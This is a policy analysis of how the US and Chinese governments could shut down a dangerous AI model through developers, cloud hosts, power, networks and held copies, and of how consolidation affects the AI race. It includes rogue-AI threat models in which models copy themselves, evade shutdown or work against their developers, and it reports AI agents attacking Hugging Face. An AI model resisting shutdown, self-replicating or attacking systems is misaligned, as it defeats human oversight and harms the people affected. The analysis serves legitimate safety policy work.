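A government that wants to shut down a model should normally start with the developer, which can stop that model and leave everything else running. Anthropic did this in June 2026, when it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide the same evening the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using them. Kahn notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available. Customers could switch to those, although software built around Fable 5 might not have worked as well with them.

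This was an easy test because Anthropic obeyed, its own systems were working normally, and neither model was trying to avoid a shutdown. The letter also let the company's American staff keep using both models, so the case shows how fast a developer can cut off customers but gives little evidence about stopping copies inside a laboratory. OpenAI's experience in July is better evidence about internal shutdowns. The company took five days to stop the main model after linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack.

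In China, the CAC could probably end a public service just as quickly. But when it restricted DiDi in 2021, existing customers could still use the app, so an order against an AI company would also have to cover its servers.

A shutdown order to the developer fails if the company refuses, misjudges which systems are involved or has lost control of them. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act is meant to reduce the last risk by requiring companies to maintain a working way to shut down their systems, with detailed rules due 90 days after it becomes law, according to Broadband Breakfast. Companies could then test the procedure before an accident, but the requirement would not help stop copies they never controlled.

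### The cloud host

A host can suspend a customer's account without the customer's help. This would help if a developer resisted an order, or if its AI agents had taken over the tools its staff would use to stop them. The main drawback is that the account may also contain the developer's safe models, its customers' data and the records investigators need. A careful host would freeze the machines and save their contents first, which takes longer.

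Hosts know who rents their machines, but they do not usually know what programs are running on them. Amazon could find Anthropic's account fairly easily. Finding every customer who runs a particular open-weight model is much harder, because it means inspecting private workloads or asking customers to say what they run. Some customers would also move the model to another host before the search reached them.

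China's national platform for monitoring and dispatching computing jobs covers about 72% of the country's AI capacity, CGTN reports. It is meant to match customers with spare machines, but in an emergency it might show officials where a large job was running, or at least where a blocked one could move. However, it doesn't necessarily let them stop a program on a company's private servers, and more than a quarter of capacity is not connected to it.

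The position is reversed for Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. If a ByteDance model were running in an American company's data centre in Malaysia, Beijing would have to order ByteDance to shut it down and rely on the company to comply. Washington could order the host directly, so it might be able to stop the model faster than Beijing could.

### Electricity

The state can cut a data centre's power without the developer's help and without knowing what is running there, but doing so stops everything in the building. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier laboratories, so a blackout at a shared site would affect many customers with no connection to the accident. A hospital, for example, could lose its records because another customer on the same cloud was running a dangerous agent.

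State ownership of the power grid gives China its clearest advantage here. Two companies owned by the central government, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, supply most of the country, and they have often cut power to industry. In August 2022, during a heatwave and drought, Sichuan province ordered factories in most of its cities to stop production for six days so that homes would have enough electricity. The province did not need a court's approval, and it later extended the order.

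A shutdown order from Beijing would still have to pass through several bodies. The grid around Hohhot, where Huawei's Horinger site is, belongs to a company owned by the Inner Mongolian government rather than to State Grid. The city has also invested heavily in computing. Lian (2026) puts its capacity at more than 125,000 PFLOPS, 96% of it for AI, and describes an annual fund of 128 million yuan to support the industry. Local officials would probably obey a clear order from Beijing, but they would have good reason to ask whether shutting down one building would be enough.

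Texas has gone further than any other American state in making large electricity users easy to disconnect. Under Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, users of 75 MW or more that connect to the main Texas grid after 2025 must install equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator orders emergency blackouts. Many new AI data centres are well above that threshold.

The law is about keeping the grid stable, so a dangerous model would not by itself be a reason to use it. Any power cut may also fail to stop a model, because a data centre can keep it running on backup generators. In some shortages the grid operator can tell large users either to reduce demand or to switch to their generators, since both help the grid equally.

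Almost every large data centre has batteries and generators to keep it running when grid power is cut, and Epoch's satellite images show them at Horinger too. The diesel typically lasts a day or more. An effective shutdown order must therefore cover the generators as well as the grid supply, and someone has to go to the site if its operator won't cooperate.

Some American campuses generate their own power. SpaceXAI has powered its sites around Memphis with its own gas turbines. The original Colossus is also beside a 1.1-gigawatt gas plant, according to Lockwood, who keeps notes on AI data centres. That plant belongs to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which the federal government owns, so the US government has a little of the control over electricity that people associate with the Chinese government.

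A model's weights stay on disk after a power cut, and developers regularly save their progress during training so that they can restart after a fault. Restoring power could therefore bring back the danger within hours unless someone had removed the model first.

### The network

Disconnecting a data centre from the internet stops its model from reaching customers or attacking other systems, but the model can keep running inside. Disconnecting may be the safest first step if officials fear an attack and want to preserve evidence. It works less well if the developer's engineers need the same connection to send a stop command.

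China has shown that it can disconnect a whole region. After deadly riots in Urumqi on 5 July 2009, the authorities blocked text messages and international calls and cut off most internet access in Xinjiang, a region of about 22 million people. Residents could still open a limited number of local websites, including some for banking and government services. Some business people travelled to the neighbouring province of Gansu to check their email. The authorities restored access to two state news sites in late December, text messages in January and full internet access on 14 May 2010, more than ten months after the riots.

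The cut-off is good evidence that the state can control its carriers and sustain a shutdown despite heavy economic costs. It is weaker evidence about AI, because the aim was to stop people communicating, and the shutdown still served that aim when a few users got around it. A model that could copy itself might need only one open connection to do so. Cutting off Xinjiang today would also interrupt customers in other parts of China. China Daily's *Riding AI boom, NW China emerges as key computing hub* (2026) describes a new computing cluster in the city of Hami, where telecom and cloud companies have moved in.

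No American government has attempted anything similar. Thousands of private networks carry the country's traffic, and many large companies have their own cables. A single site is much easier to isolate than a region, because its owner can disconnect it and a few carriers supply it. Isolating a single site therefore looks like the only realistic version of this measure for an American AI accident.

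### Copies held elsewhere

A large open-weight model can run on a single server. Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights. Stored at half a byte each, they take up around 500 gigabytes. A server with eight 80-gigabyte chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, so it can run the model, though slowly for many users at once. Such a server draws about 10 kilowatts, while the Texas rule starts at about 75 megawatts, 7,500 times as much.

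Either government could ask download sites to remove an open model's files, which would slow the spread of new copies. After that, officials would have to rely on each holder to delete the model, and could search only premises they knew about. Companies that had built products on the model would lose them, while anyone with bad intentions would keep a copy. Deleting copies abroad would require help from other governments, some of which might not believe the model was dangerous. A closed model raises the same problem if someone steals its weights, but officials would probably have one thief to find rather than thousands of lawful users.

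The most extreme case is a model that has spread around the world and threatens people on a huge scale. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers three options the United States might try at short notice and without other countries' help: an electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions in space, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI programs that would hunt the rogue model.

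Vermeer doesn't expect any of them to work reliably. The pulse could wreck power systems that people need and look like the start of a nuclear war. The internet has too many independent routes for one country to close, and losing it would do enormous harm. The hunting programs do not exist yet and might themselves get out of control. He concludes that governments need to plan together before a crisis and, above all, prevent this kind of accident.

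The study deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, so its findings do not count against the steps described above. Vermeer suggests that a local power cut would probably be better than a pulse when officials know where the model is. The two kinds of measure suit different moments, with local shutdowns useful while there are few copies and someone knows where they are.

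### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 copies of a model are running when a government decides to stop it. The number is invented, and the same calculation applies in China and the United States.

In the first case the model is closed and nobody has stolen its weights. Its developer rents machines from three cloud providers, which run 500, 300 and 200 copies. Each provider runs a fifth of its copies in other countries.

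In the second case the model has open weights and people have already downloaded it. The developer runs 100 copies on its own domestic machines. Customers run 300 on three domestic clouds, and companies, universities and hospitals run 200 on their own domestic machines. The other 400 are abroad, where the orders to clouds and utilities don't apply. The clouds can identify 80% of the copies on their systems, and officials can find half of the copies on private machines.

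| Order, taken alone | Closed model: copies stopped | Open-weight model: copies stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Developer must end its service | 100% | 10% |
| All three clouds must stop the model | 80% | 24% |
| Utilities and sites must cut all power at known locations | 80% | 50% |
| Carriers must disconnect the same locations | None, but 80% are isolated | None, but 50% are isolated |
| Known private holders must stop their copies | No such copies | 10% |
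| All orders together | 100% | 50% |

An order to only the largest cloud would stop 40% of the closed model's copies, because a fifth of the 500 copies on that cloud are abroad, where the order doesn't apply. For the open-weight model, cutting power would stop the 60 copies that the clouds missed, because it doesn't depend on identifying them, but it would also shut down every other customer in those buildings. Without power cuts, the remaining orders would stop 44% of the copies. A government might reasonably decide that stopping the extra 6% was not worth cutting power to three clouds.

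The result for the closed model depends almost entirely on whether the developer can and will obey. If it can't or won't, the cloud providers can still stop 80% of the copies, or all of them if their foreign sites follow the same instruction. The result for the open-weight model depends more on how many copies are abroad. If 70% were abroad instead of 40%, with the domestic copies divided in the same proportions, all the orders together would stop only 25% of the copies.

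Percentages can also make a shutdown look more successful than it is. If a government stopped 99% of an AI's copies, but the rest could spread to spare machines and double every day, the original number would be running again in about a week. An ordinary chatbot does not spread this way, so stopping 99% of its copies would end most of the harm.

### Could China switch off its AI more easily?

China's authoritarian government and state-owned utilities would make it easier to shut AI down, though not as simple as people often assume. If a developer resisted, Beijing could order the cloud host, the grid operator and the telecom carriers to cut off service without waiting for a judge. The managers of the grid and the carriers owe their jobs to the Party-state. The power cuts in Sichuan and the long disconnection of Xinjiang show that Beijing will accept large economic losses. An American official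 would have to persuade several private companies, any of which could go to court.

But China's advantage comes from its control over companies and infrastructure, so it shrinks when copies of a model run elsewhere. Most leading Chinese developers have let anyone download their best models, and many of the people running them are abroad, where Beijing's orders have no force. Data centre ownership also varies widely within China, and smuggled chips add a further difficulty because their owners may not want to reveal where the chips are.

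America's best models are closed, and its compute is physically more concentrated than China's. The five American sites in the earlier table together have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, more than twice China's estimated total. The US government could stop a very large part of frontier AI by persuading a few companies. It already stopped two models on a Friday evening by sending a letter to the company that ran them.

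Training differs somewhat because it needs many chips working together for weeks. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 operations. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, that is about four million chip-hours, or 17 days on 10,000 chips. Either government should be able to find a cluster of that size if it is looking. But the same run would take less than six months on 1,000 chips, which draw one or two megawatts and make up about 0.05% of China's compute. Closing the giant sites would stop the most advanced training in both countries, but a determined group could still train a model like K2.5 at a smaller site.

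If the developer of a closed model cooperated, either government would have perhaps a 90% chance of getting the public service shut down within a day of a clear order. If the developer refused, the chance of shutting it down within three days would be about 90% in China and 60% in the United States. Neither government would have more than a 5% chance of stopping nearly all copies of a popular open-weight model within a month.

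These odds would improve for Beijing if more Chinese companies followed Alibaba in keeping their best models closed. The Chinese state controls the country's electricity and network, so a closed model on domestic servers would be about as easy to switch off as a frontier model can be.

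## Whether unequal consolidation would speed up the race

A government that takes control of its own AI companies after an accident still cannot control its rival's. If Washington halted training for three months, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up. If Beijing put its laboratories under the security services, American officials might conclude that China was building a weapon. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) warn in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* of a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself frighten the other into taking similar ones.

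Unequal consolidation could also slow the race, because a government may be able to enforce a pause that competing companies would never agree to. A simple mathematical model helps separate the two effects.

### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

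A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI itself and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a working AI, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity", which measures how much it minds the rival's victory. At an enmity of 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader has a certain lead and chooses a safety level, s. The follower then has two options:

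- It can let the leader win. The AI works with probability s and is then worth 1 − enmity to the follower, so this option is worth s × (1 − enmity).
- It can win by cutting its own safety to just below s − lead. The AI then works with a probability of about s − lead and is worth 1, so this option is worth about s − lead.

The follower overtakes only if s − lead is greater than s × (1 − enmity), which simplifies to s > lead / enmity. The leader can take precautions up to that point, but any more would tempt the follower to overtake. Since safety can't exceed 1, the leader's choice is:

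s = min(1, lead / enmity)

This matches the result in the paper.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 83% |

In the top row, both options are worth 0.2 to the follower, so it has no reason to overtake. The numbers have no natural unit, and the percentages are not forecasts.

### What consolidation could change

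The leader's safety depends on its lead divided by the enmity, so consolidation makes the race safer only if it raises that ratio. A national project that extended the American lead from 0.3 to 0.4 but raised enmity from 0.6 to 1 would lower safety from 0.5 to 0.4.

Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but only the follower's enters the calculation. So how careful the leading American developer can be depends on how much China fears an American victory. American hostility to China matters indirectly, through policies that make China more afraid.

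The leader's safety also depends on who the follower is. An American company's closest rival is usually another American company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader is only 0.05 ahead of the next American company and the enmity between them is 0.3. The leader's safety would be 0.17. If the American companies merged, their closest rival would be China, and with a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6, safety would rise to 0.5. This example shows why Armstrong and colleagues generally favour merging teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.6, enmity is 0.6 and all teams know each other's capabilities, their formula gives an 83% chance of disaster with five teams and 67% with two.

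The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. With the same settings and two teams, it is 67% if they know each other's capability, 75% if each knows only its own, and 50% if neither knows even its own. A state project that hid its progress would move the race from the 67% case to the 75% case.

But secrecy can also reduce the danger. If capabilities range up to 3, so that capability matters much more than cutting corners, the chance of disaster is 19% when the teams know each other's capability and 9% when each knows only its own. A team that knows its rival's capability takes risks whenever the two are close, while one that doesn't takes risks only when it is weak.

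### What the model leaves out

In the model, the teams choose once and can't react to later events. It has no governments, theft, copying or sabotage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster hurts every team equally, which would be wrong for an accident that killed people in only one country.

Teams in the model also know exactly how safe they are, whereas OpenAI did not have that knowledge before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Precautions don't always slow a company down, because it also loses time if its agents crash its own systems.

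*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a more pessimistic model, in which the players race as if the risk did not exist, however large the shared catastrophe. A player who expects the rival to deploy its AI anyway gains little protection from holding back. If this is right, an accident that made everyone more afraid of AI would not by itself slow anyone down. Each side would also need a reason to expect the other to hold back.

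### What a pause would cost

The June export directive against Anthropic lasted 18 days. If all American progress stopped for that long while China continued at full speed, a four-month lead would shrink by about 15% (18 of roughly 122 days), and a lead of six to nine months would shrink by 7% to 10%. The actual directive reduced the lead by less, because it did not stop any training.

China probably wouldn't continue at full speed, because its developers learn partly from American models. They can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" distillation of models such as Claude and GPT, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless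 and said many AI companies use the technique.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, but that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. This implies that China would progress at an average of one-third to two-thirds of its normal speed during the halt. The table applies both assumptions to a four-month lead.

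| Length of American halt | Lead lost if China keeps its full speed | Lead lost if China needs a year to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| 18 days | 15% | 5% |
| 3 months | 75% | 25% |
| 6 months | All of it, and China moves two months ahead | 50% |

For a short halt, the middle column is probably closer to the truth, because Chinese developers could keep copying models already on sale and would run out of useful material only as they caught up. The right-hand column is more plausible for a halt of many months. In the race model, if a lead of 0.3 represented four months and enmity stayed at 0.6, a three-month halt would cut the leader's later safety from 0.5 to about 0.13 on the first assumption and 0.38 on the second.

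Other writers also think that copying keeps China close. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold American advantage in compute is worth one to two years. The measured lead is shorter, perhaps partly because of copying. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, helped write the AI 2027 scenario for the AI Futures Project, so the two estimates are not independent. *America First*, an online essay, argues that slowing American laboratories would probably slow open models elsewhere too, but says this is speculation. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying its models, thinks that preventing distillation and the evasion of export controls could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

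AI Futures Project adds that American companies' security is too weak to keep out a determined state, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal. A pause could even lengthen the American lead if companies used it to improve their security. That is a big condition, because securing a laboratory against foreign spies takes much longer than ordering a pause, which a government can do in a day.

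### The argument over a national AI project

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people). Supporters' strongest argument for such a project is that whoever first builds superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will have a decisive military advantage, so the United States must build it first.

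In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption for the sake of argument and conclude that racing would be self-defeating. If superintelligence could disable China's nuclear deterrent, Beijing would see an American project to build it as a threat to China's existence. China might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps with conventional or cyber weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Secrecy would not prevent an attack, because the project would be too large to hide.

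A system able to defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave less time to develop safeguards. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it would have enough power to overwhelm the courts and Congress.

The disagreement is partly about which kind of game describes the race. Supporters of racing tend to treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to race. The table ranks the outcomes for one country, with 4 as the best.

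| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| Only the rival races | 1 | 1 |

If these ranks were real payoffs, a country in a trust dilemma should hold back only if it thought the other was more than 50% likely to do the same. The exact threshold means little, but a takeover's appearance matters because each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Putting an American laboratory under military command would make Chinese restraint less likely, whereas a halt that Chinese inspectors could check might make it more likely. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) similarly argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

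Supporters of a national project consider this kind of trust naive. Katzke and Futerman reply that inspectors could verify an agreement because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI. This is the weakest part of their argument, because the companies that train frontier models also run them for paying customers, often on the same kinds of chips. An inspector would need to know what the chips were being used for as well as where they were.

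The military assumption is also open to doubt. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If so, governments have less reason to race or to attack a rival's project. But a government that wrongly feared a first strike might still act too quickly in a crisis.

### Deterrence by sabotage

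Another proposal for restraining a race comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They expect states to sabotage any rival that tries to gain a decisive advantage through AI, first through spying and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, by attacking data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. A country that knew sabotage would make its project fail would have little reason to rush.

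Critics accept that sabotage is possible but doubt that it would deter reliably. RAND analysts, including Michael Mazarr, questioned whether either side could disable enough of a large and dispersed programme. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that the plan needed clearer red lines and better ways to detect when a rival had crossed them. A dangerous advance in AI could happen inside an ordinary data centre, where it would be much harder to detect than a nuclear explosion.

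Consolidation would change this balance in both directions. Moving a country's best researchers and chips to a few sites would give saboteurs an easier target, which might strengthen deterrence. But if the state also hid the project, its rival would have to guess how advanced the project was. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so the two sides could disagree widely about who was ahead.

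A threat of sabotage would also make real accidents harder to interpret. If a Chinese model failed and damaged a power grid, the MSS would be inclined to look for foreign involvement, especially if American strategists had published plans to make Chinese AI malfunction. Beijing might then respond to its own developer's mistake as though it were an American attack.

### The AI 2027 scenario

In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, consolidation has both effects. In mid-2026 China nationalises its AI research and begins moving its compute to one huge site. China later steals the weights of a leading American model. By late 2027 the United States is only slightly ahead, and the best American model shows signs of working against its developer.

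The story then has two endings. In one, an American oversight committee presses on because it fears China, and AI eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the committee slows down. The president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer most of the trailing American companies' compute to the leading company, giving that company enough of an advantage over China to rebuild its model more safely. Consolidation in China speeds up the race in the story, but the American slowdown also depends on consolidation.

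Unlike in the scenario, Beijing is not known to have merged its leading laboratories. The scenario has AI fully automating coding in early 2027, but the team's members now give median dates between 2027 and 2030. The pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the forecasting model behind the original dates for assuming ever-faster progress without good evidence. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the scenario gives the leading AI extraordinary powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If those defences also improved, concentrating AI in one laboratory would look less necessary and more dangerous.

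The slower ending also relies on a use of the Defense Production Act that no court has tested. The scenario is useful for seeing how a government might reason under pressure, but it is not evidence that consolidation would work.

### How consolidation could slow the race

The simplest benefit of consolidation would be that fewer people have to agree to a pause. An American company that pauses alone may lose customers to a domestic rival within weeks, so each waits for the others. A federal order covering all of them would remove that problem. A common order in China would remove even more of this competitive pressure, because China has more developers.

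A state can also check that a pause is real. AI Futures Project suggests requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for training new models. Companies could keep earning money, and auditors inside them would check how they used their chips. A milder rule would reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research whose results the company must publish. The group thinks the US government could impose a pause with very little preparation, though the government's legal power to do so is doubtful.

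For illustration, the group supposes a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover if development proceeds at full speed, and about 40% if the United States regulates carefully while staying ahead of China. Both figures are guesses about an unprecedented event, and a 40% chance would still be appalling. The group expects a pause by the United States alone to gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or decades.

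An agreement to pause would require governments that can enforce it. A US president who can't legally stop a training run has little to offer Beijing, and Beijing has little to offer in return if a provincial government can quietly protect its local developer. Consolidation could solve both problems. But a government with enough control to enforce a pause could also end it secretly and direct the same laboratories to race. Other countries' ability to inspect the laboratories may therefore matter as much as who controls them.

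### What leaders said about pace in 2026

The argument became public on 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for slower AI development. He also wanted to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. The Los Angeles Times reported that Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

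Hall, Pan and Baptista report in *L'IA chinoise n'est pas assez performante pour détecter les risques* that Chinese researchers and state media complained that a slowdown could preserve the American lead. The complaint has some merit, because a country that is behind loses more from a freeze, especially if its rival also restricts its access to chips. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like on those terms.

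Beijing rejected a slowdown without rejecting control of AI. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, discusses the rejection alongside Chen Yixin's essay on AI's dangers, published the day before. According to the Bulgarian news site Vesti, China's leadership sees domestic regulation and the international race as entirely separate matters. China could therefore tighten control at home after an accident and still refuse to slow down. MIRI records that the Chinese vice-premier Ding Xuexiang had also warned against "reckless competition among countries" in January 2025.

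On 17 September Eric Xu of Huawei told reporters that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they too could feel the risks, according to The Standard's *Huawei's Xu says Chinese AI not powerful enough yet*. He also called for a balance between development and managing risk. Huawei sells AI chips and would profit from faster development. Xu added that Chinese progress was relatively transparent because most Chinese models are open, while perhaps only the American companies knew how advanced their own models were, the Chinese technology site IT Home reported. China may therefore be racing without knowing how far ahead the United States is.

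American officials mostly spoke about winning. On 13 September Trump played down calls to slow AI, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Clayton, the head of the Super Intelligence Force, said in October that "the risk of not being first is high", as quoted in Townhall (2026), a conservative news site. He argued that being first would make it easier to deal with AI's dangers. The race model partly supports him, since a longer lead lets the leader take more precautions. But the leader has to take them, and must avoid frightening its rival in the meantime.

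### Whether anyone sped up

None of these statements shows that a company trained a model sooner or spent less time testing it. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", which is hard to reconcile with the most alarmed American speeches.

China also has limited room to accelerate. According to The Standard, Xu said Huawei could not make enough AI computing equipment to meet domestic demand. If chips are the bottleneck, a more frightened government can move them from one developer to another but can't quickly get many more. The reported 2 trillion yuan plan for data centres would be a real increase in effort, but it fits China's long-standing policy of self-reliance at least as well as a reaction to anything Americans said in 2026.

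Moonshot released Kimi K3 five weeks after the export directive against Anthropic, but it must have started work on the model well before the directive. The timing therefore doesn't show that Moonshot was taking advantage of it. In the United States, OpenAI did reduce its effort when it stopped all training and use of the main model behind the Hugging Face attack, but this affected only one model at one company.

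Better evidence of a faster race would be a clear break from earlier trends in:

- the compute that developers use for their largest training runs;
- orders for chips and electricity;
- the time developers spend on safety tests before using or releasing a model;
- the number of researchers and chips that a state moves into a single project.

A fall in testing time would be the most worrying change, because developers could be taking more risks even if new models arrived no faster. Outsiders can see some of these changes in company accounts and satellite images, but they can't see how much testing is done. They may also misjudge what the other side is working on. A column in The Korea Times cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who argues that Chinese work on self-improving AI is further advanced than many Westerners realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it differently.

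### Three cases

The United States leads throughout the table, which starts from a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.6. The changes are invented to show the direction of each effect.

| Who consolidates | Form it takes | Lead | China's enmity | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.50 |
| Only China | Strict limits on developers | 0.35 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Only China | Pooled project under the security services | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
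| Only the United States | Long halt to training | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Only the United States | Pooled military project | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Both | Halts that each can check | 0.30 | 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Both | Secret military projects | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.33 |

If only China consolidated and its main aim was to restrict its developers, Americans would have little reason to hurry. The chance that American developers would measurably speed up in response within a year is perhaps 15%. A pooled Chinese project would be more alarming and would raise that chance to nearer 45%. Yet pooling would not bring China level with the United States, because half of China's AI compute is about 950,000 H100-equivalents, less than Colossus 2 alone has. The greater danger is that American officials would overestimate a project they couldn't see and tell American companies to skip precautions.

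If the United States consolidated and China did not, an American halt of more than three months would tempt China to catch up. But Chinese developers would still be short of chips, and would gradually have fewer new American models to copy. There is perhaps a 35% chance that these developers would measurably speed up within a year, and a 20% chance that Beijing would impose comparable limits on training. An American military project would be more provocative than a halt, even though it would leave China further behind. If the United States started one, there is about a 60% chance that Beijing would start its own pooled project within two years. An American takeover on that scale is unlikely.

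If both governments consolidated control of their laboratories, the result would depend heavily on whom they blamed for the accident. If both accepted that a developer had lost control of its model, each would have its own reason to stop, and neither would lose much of its position by pausing if the other paused too. In that case, there is perhaps a 50% chance that the two countries' combined effort on the largest training runs would fall below its earlier trend for at least six months. If each suspected the other of sabotage, the chance would be closer to 15%, because each government would control its laboratories and have a reason to hide what they were doing.

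## The warning channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 China and the United States agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The channel could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, and give it time to protect its own systems. By late November neither government had publicly shown that the channel worked.

### What the two governments agreed

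In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi first agreed to hold official talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had held one earlier round, in Geneva in May 2024. Chinese officials indicated that August that there would be a second round, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue* (2024). It never took place. The next session was in September 2026, just before Xi's state visit to Washington. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported beforehand that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would lead the American side. China's commerce ministry counted the session as part of the regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

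Trump and Xi agreed to set up the channel during the state visit of 23–25 September. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) gives the American version of the agreement, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its passage on AI. The Chinese version is the seventh of eight points in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

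| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Their purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreement to establish a bilateral channel for AI incidents |

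The two versions differ mainly in Trump's preferred term for the technology. Trump said Xi liked the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it respected the American wording.

A bigger problem is that neither text contains much. Arab48, an Arabic news site, pointed out that the fact sheet leaves out who will run the channel, how it will work and which incidents will trigger it, and the Chinese text leaves out the same things. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The channel is therefore a political promise that either leader could drop.

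Trump immediately set limits on the channel. He told reporters that he was "not looking to open it up" to China while the United States was ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

Bessent gave the fullest account of the plan in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he described the channel as a direct way for either side to warn the other promptly about serious incidents. The governments were still setting it up when he spoke.

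### What Shenzhen produced

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account of the meeting also included a pledge to cooperate more on AI.

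The next day Bessent said in an interview that the two leaders had agreed to something more specific, that AI should not start major military operations without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This goes further than an understanding Xi reached with President Biden in Lima in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But it is a rule about weapons and would not help anyone report an accident.

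Trump said the same day that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

No public account up to 21 November mentions a separate session of the AI dialogue, a test of the channel or an office that would answer it. The two governments may have treated the leaders' meeting as the promised November exchange, or officials may have met privately. The leaders' next planned meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in December, is the obvious time to announce the missing details.

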